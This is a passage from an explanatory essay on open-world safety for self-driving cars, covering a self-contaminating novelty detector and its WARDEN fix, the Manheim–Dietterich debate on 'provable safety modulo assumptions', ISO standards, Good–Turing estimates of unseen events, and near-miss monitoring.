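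Balachandran shows how a detector can get worse if it always stores its most unusual inputs as examples of unknowns. Unknown inputs often arrive in bursts, with long stretches of known inputs between them. During such a stretch, the detector stores known inputs as unknowns. Similar known inputs then resemble the stored examples, so the detector stores more of them.

Let ρ be the share of stored inputs that are in the wrong group. Balachandran found that the chance of the next stored input being wrong rises almost in a straight line with ρ, as a + bρ. If b is less than 1, the share settles where ρ = a + bρ, which gives

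ρ = a / (1 − b)

With a = 0.045, 9% of the stored inputs end up being wrong if the slope b is 0.5, and 90% if it is 0.95. If b is 1 or more, the store eventually fills up with wrong inputs. The measured slopes were around 0.95, and in bursty streams with few unknowns, more than 90% of the inputs stored as unknown were in fact known.

In those streams, storing flagged inputs lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.163 compared with leaving the detector unchanged, while storing accepted inputs lowered it by only 0.026. When Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds, the losses were 0.114 and 0.028. The sizes of these losses need confirmation elsewhere, because the work is a preprint by a single independent researcher and the streams were assembled from existing data sets.

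Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, breaks the loop by comparing each candidate with a fixed reserve of known examples instead of the growing store. It computes an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 for known inputs, and stores an input as unknown only if its e-value is at least 10. A known input therefore has at most a 10% chance of being stored. The stream cannot change the reserve, so the limit on wrong entries holds even if someone chooses the unknown inputs to corrupt the store. In the main experiments, the share of wrong entries never exceeded 11.1%. Because the e-values are conformal, the proof still requires known inputs in operation to be exchangeable with the reserve.

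This certificate prevents harm but does not improve detection. WARDEN ranks inputs with the original, fixed score, so its AUROC is unchanged by design, and Balachandran reports that the stored unknowns did not help it detect more unknown inputs at a given false-alarm rate. On this evidence, storing inputs has no benefit for an engineer.

The threshold may still need updating as known inputs drift, and Balachandran proves a limit on how well any method can do this without labels. Take a stream of 1,000 inputs, of which 50 are unknown and 95 are known inputs that look exactly like them. A second stream looks identical, but all 145 of these inputs are known ones whose appearance has drifted. A detector that may flag at most 10% of known inputs can flag only 100 of the 145 in the second stream. It cannot tell the streams apart, so it flags the same share in the first, and catches at most 100/145,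 or 69%, of the unknowns. In general, if a share π of the stream is unknown and the false-alarm limit is α, the most that a detector can be sure of catching in this worst case is

α / (π + α(1 − π))

Balachandran's method for updating the threshold kept false alarms below the 10% limit in all 1,695 drifted test cases and caught a median of 67% of the unknowns that a threshold set with labels would have caught. The theorem applies only to methods that use no labels, so a person who checked some of the 145 inputs could tell drift from novelty.

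## Can safety in an open world be proved?

To prove that a whole car is safe, engineers would have to combine guarantees about its sensors, perception software and driving decisions. In 2024 David Manheim argued that such a proof is possible for a narrow definition of safety. Dietterich replied that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would depend on a novelty detector that nobody can guarantee.

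### A plan for a provably safe car

Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed building the proof in layers:

- The car runs on a small operating-system core that engineers have proved free of certain software errors, such as buffer overflows and deadlocks.
- Its sensors have known failure rates, with error detection and backups.
- Its driving follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules meant to ensure that a car does not cause accidents.
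- A neural network may do the driving, but a simple program with proven behaviour blocks any command that would break the rules.

RSS comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, asked what minimal requirements every self-driving car must satisfy and how anyone could verify them. As Manheim explains the rule for pedestrians, a car must always be able to accelerate for a reaction time ρ, then brake, and still stay at least 50 cm away from the person. If the car travels at speed v, accelerates at a and brakes at b, it needs a distance of

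d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

The Uber car in Tempe was travelling at about 20 metres a second. If it had accelerated at 2 m/s² during a 1-second reaction time and then braked at 6 m/s², it would have needed about 61 metres to stop. Radar detected the woman about 107 metres away, so a car that followed the rule could have stopped in time. But a program can apply the rule only if the perception software reports a person who may enter the car's path, and Uber's software never reported one.

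The result also depends on the value of b. On ice that allows braking of only 1.5 m/s², the same car needs about 182 metres, and a program that still uses 6 m/s² will approve a dangerous speed. One commenter on the post cited slippery roads and misread road layouts as reasons to doubt the proof. Manheim answered that engineers already handle such problems with ordinary reliability analysis. He had said from the start that any proof would be conditional. Engineers would prove that the car will not crash in some situation if Newtonian physics is correct, but they would not prove Newtonian physics.

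### Dietterich's objection

In a comment on the post, Dietterich wrote that Manheim was following the standard methods of safety engineering, which work well for known hazards. Those methods rely on the failure probabilities of components such as brakes and landing gear. He gave an argument against extending them to perception:

1. A controller can act cautiously only if the perception system accurately reports its uncertainty.
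2. That uncertainty includes novelty, so the system needs a way to detect unknown inputs.
3. Detecting them requires a representation that separates unknown inputs from known ones.
4. Nobody can guarantee that a representation does this.
5. Therefore, nobody can prove safety in an open world.

Dietterich's conclusion refers to "perfect" quantification of uncertainty, which is more than a controller needs. If the chance that a lane is blocked is 1% and the system reports 5%, the car slows down unnecessarily but stays safe, because only underestimates are dangerous. A proof therefore needs an upper limit on the danger that is low enough for the car to drive at all. The system has no basis for such a limit when an object's features match those of an empty road, so the argument still holds under this weaker requirement.

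He also described uncertainty about in-distribution inputs as a solved problem, which is true only on average. Engineers can check on known data whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and adjust the confidence if they are not. But if one image in ten comes from night driving, a classifier could be right on 95% of daytime images and 45% of night images and still be right 90% of the time overall, so 90% confidence would be far too high for a car driving at night.

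Coverage is another difficulty. An input can belong to the training distribution even if the model has learned little about it, as with the rare European road sign described by Hodge and colleagues. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich listed verifiable uncertainty quantification among the goals for future research and called for more than statistical guarantees of correctness.

The overlap bound supports his claim about representations, since no score can separate inputs that have the same features. He added that once the representation separates known and unknown inputs, flexible density estimators can detect the unknown ones. That is somewhat optimistic, given how many examples such estimators can need when there are hundreds of features.

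Dietterich stated as a belief, not a theorem, that a guarantee is impossible. The impossibility theorems support him if designers assume nothing about the unknowns, and designers cannot check the assumptions that would permit a guarantee. His argument therefore rules out an unconditional proof of safety, but it does not show that any particular car is unsafe or that a proof based on such assumptions is worthless.

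Perception is also only part of the problem, because a car may detect an object correctly and still be wrong about where it will go. Dietterich noted that a car must predict what pedestrians, dogs, toddlers, deer and kangaroos will do, and that companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport whose riders move in unfamiliar ways.

### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

Manheim agreed that safety in an open world cannot be proved as a general claim, but denied that this affected the narrower goal of designing a car that does not cause accidents. He compared it to software security, where programmers can prove that code is free of certain vulnerabilities even though an attacker may still trick an employee into revealing a password. He argued that demanding a solution to that kind of trickery before anyone works on securing the code would hold back progress where it is possible.

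The narrower goal depends heavily on the word "cause". Manheim's post originally claimed that cars following RSS would "have" accidents only if their sensors were incorrect. After a commenter objected, he changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out where the car cannot avoid them and for events such as lightning strikes. The change is reasonable, because no car can avoid every person who jumps in front of it. But responsibility is hard to define formally. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted earlier. A guarantee that the car is not at fault is also weaker than what most passengers would mean by "safe".

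Dietterich's objection applies even to this weaker guarantee. RSS takes the positions of surrounding objects as given. If the perception software misses a crate in the road and the car hits it, the car has caused the accident. Manheim's plan allows for this through the sensors' failure rates, but an unfamiliar object, unlike a broken part in one sensor, can cause errors in several sensors' perception at once. Suppose that two cameras each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If both feed networks trained on the same images, both can miss an object that neither network has learned to represent, and the combined rate may be close to one in 1,000. The measured rate also applies only to the kinds of obstacle in the test.

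A proof that code has no buffer overflow holds regardless of what employees do, but a proof that a car obeys RSS depends on perception, because the rules use perception's output. Manheim's reply therefore preserves the conditional theorem but leaves open whether its main condition holds on the road.

The two men largely settled their disagreement when Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed and added "[Modulo Assumptions]" to his title. The broader research programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also depends on assumptions. It combines a specification of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the system against both, so the verifier's result can be no more reliable than the world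 model.

The wording is useful because some assumptions are much easier to test than others. "The software recognises every hazard" is impossible to test. "The lidar detects every solid object taller than 20 cm within 80 metres, in dry weather" is still an assumption, but engineers can measure how often it fails and monitor the weather.

### Treating every solid object as an obstacle

A car can avoid a crate without classifying it. Radar and lidar measure distance, so a separate safety program could ignore object classes and brake whenever something solid lies within the stopping distance. In many common cases, the system would then not need to recognise that an object is new, whether it is a fallen ladder, an overturned lorry or an animal absent from the training images. The program would also brake for an object that the camera software had mislabelled with high confidence.

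The approach fails for hazards that are not solid objects. A missing bridge deck, a deep flood or a sheet of ice may return nothing that looks like an obstacle. Lidar also cannot reliably detect some solid objects at a distance, because they reflect too little light or are too thin or too low. Steam, spray, falling leaves and a drifting plastic bag can produce readings where there is nothing worth braking for. To filter these out, the program needs a rule for deciding which readings matter, and that rule may cause it to ignore an unusual object.

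A program that stops for everything reduces the risk of hitting an unknown object but raises the risk of being hit from behind.

Moving objects are harder still to handle. Uber's software applied a version of the obstacle rule to objects labelled "other", but the woman was not yet in the car's path while it still had room to stop. A safer rule would assume that any object might move into the path. At 20 metres a second, the car in the earlier example takes about 4.7 seconds to stop, during which a person running at 3 metres a second covers 14 metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within 14 metres of its path, and on a city street there is nearly always someone that close. At 5 metres a second, the distance falls to about 6.5 metres, but few people would accept such a slow car outside a car park.

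One commenter made a similar objection to Manheim's proposal to check the network's commands with a simple program, arguing that the program would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow commands that nobody could prove safe. Manheim accepted that this was the most challenging part of his plan but thought it solvable, since most RSS rules only require the program to limit speed or keep a distance. That seems plausible for cars in marked lanes, whose possible movements are limited, but less so for people, animals and new kinds of vehicle. Independent sensing is still worth having, because it relies on narrower assumptions about size, reflectivity, weather and movement instead of an assumption about every object the car might meet.

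### What safety practice does instead

Safety engineers usually define an operational design domain, such as motorways in daylight without snow, and claim safety only within it. In the standard procedure, as Dietterich describes it, designers list the known hazards, each a set of situations likely to lead to harm. They add a safety margin around each hazard, then design a controller that performs as well as possible while respecting the margins.

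Designing against a list of hazards makes a system robust to those hazards but can leave it fragile elsewhere. Designers who reduce cost and weight tend to leave little margin, so a small change in conditions can cause a kind of failure they never considered. Restricting a system to a defined operating domain does not rule out unknown inputs either, because a car that can check whether it is on a motorway in daylight still cannot check whether every object there is of a known kind. People may also take a system outside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain.

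The evidence for a safety claim usually goes into a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in its domain. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers include measurable requirements for any novelty detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. But the detection rate depends on which unknowns the developers choose to test. Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that works correctly 99% of the time may cause serious harm in the remaining 1%.

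ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this kind of failure. It defines its goal as "the absence of unreasonable risk" from hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. The Tempe crash illustrates the difference, because the radar and software worked as designed but the design could not handle a person crossing midblock.

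ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It has separate parts on the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios and from unknown ones. Manufacturers set criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable, then gather evidence that the vehicle meets them. Meeting the criteria supports a judgement that the risk is acceptable, but does not prove that no unknown hazard exists. The standard also covers what manufacturers should observe once the vehicles are in use and how they should resolve the problems they find. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

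ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the risk that inadequate outputs from an AI component will make a vehicle behave dangerously. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing case for the absence of unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so developers must still show that a given network or detector is good enough. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that likewise ties the claims for a system to a defined operating domain.

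### Estimating how often new events occur

A manufacturer that cannot list the unknowns may still be able to estimate how often they will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of types seen exactly once. If N₁ of N logged events are the only examples of their types, then

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

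Suppose a fleet has logged 20,000 unusual events and sorted them by type, and 40 of them are of types seen only once. The estimated probability that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 40/20,000, or 0.2%. If we remove one event at random from the log and treat it as the next to arrive, its type will be missing from the other 19,999 events only if it is one of those 40.

If the fleet meets another million events under the same conditions, each has a 0.2% chance of being of a type absent from the original log, so about 2,000 of them will be. The estimate has some random error, because the count of 40 could easily have been 28 or 52 by chance, which would give 0.14% or 0.26%.

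The method needs no model of what the unseen events look like, which makes it attractive for an open world. It does rely on several other conditions:

- Future events must come from the same distribution as the log. A first winter, a new city or a popular new scooter can make the estimate far too low.
- Events must be roughly independent. A power cut that darkens every traffic light in a city exposes a whole fleet to the same unfamiliar situation at once.
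- Someone must notice that an event is new. If the software labels an unknown animal as a dog, the log will count another dog.
- The types must suit the purpose. If engineers record every detail, each event is unique and the estimate is 100%. If they use only "object" and "no object", the estimate is zero.

Choosing the types raises the problem of representation again, although here people can choose them after inspecting the events. Even if the estimate were zero, something new could still happen. A type that accounts for one event in 20,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 20,000 events.

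The estimate also does not measure how dangerous an unseen event will be. Most of the 2,000 may be harmless, such as an unfamiliar advertisement on a van, but a single one may kill someone. Hodge and colleagues are sceptical that probabilistic methods can show good coverage of the long tail of unseen scenarios. A manufacturer can use Good–Turing to find out that its list of scenarios is still far from complete, but the method does not provide such coverage.

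### Safety as continuing control

Conditions change, so a safety case that was sound at launch may later become invalid. Dietterich ended his reply to Manheim by recommending Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats safety as something that people and machines must control for as long as a system operates.

Dietterich summarises her model as a hierarchy of controllers. For a self-driving car, these include the driving software, the human driver, a safety monitor, the team that updates the system and government regulators. Each has to detect disturbances and compensate for them. Disturbances include unfamiliar objects, but also new regulations, budget cuts and staff departures. In his comment to Manheim, Dietterich wrote that the biggest threat is often that the organisation responsible for maintenance loses funding or staff. Under these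 pressures, systems tend to move gradually towards the limits of safe operation, even if nobody decides to make them less safe.

The Tempe crash fits this model. A better novelty detector might have helped the driving software, but it would not have corrected the operator's inattention or Uber's inadequate risk assessment.

Continuing control requires information about what is going wrong, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Near misses provide this information and are much more common than crashes. In the simplest kind, a system enters the safety margin around a known hazard, as when a car that must stay 2 metres from cyclists passes within 1.5 metres of one. The car can record this automatically if it has detected the cyclist.

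Dietterich also describes counterfactual near misses, which a simple distance check does not detect. Suppose a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car passes 2.5 metres from her and logs no violation, but if she had stayed where she was, it would have passed within half a metre. To find such cases, the manufacturer can look for people who suddenly change speed or direction near a car, then estimate how close the car would have come if they had not. This too requires predicting human movement, but the manufacturer can do it afterwards, with the full recording and no split-second deadline.

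The manufacturer's next step depends on the cause. If the car met a new kind of object, engineers can collect examples and retrain the classifier. If something hid the pedestrian from the camera, they may need another sensor, or software that reports higher uncertainty when the view is blocked. A new kind of hazard can require more extensive changes, because the system may have no variable that represents it. Dietterich therefore recommends keeping the design process "on standby" after launch, so that engineers can return to earlier decisions.

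Near-miss monitoring is weakest when the car never detected the person or object, because its log then shows an empty road. Manufacturers can find some of these cases by comparing the log with data from an independent sensor, running newer perception software on old recordings, or collecting reports from people who had to get out of the car's way.
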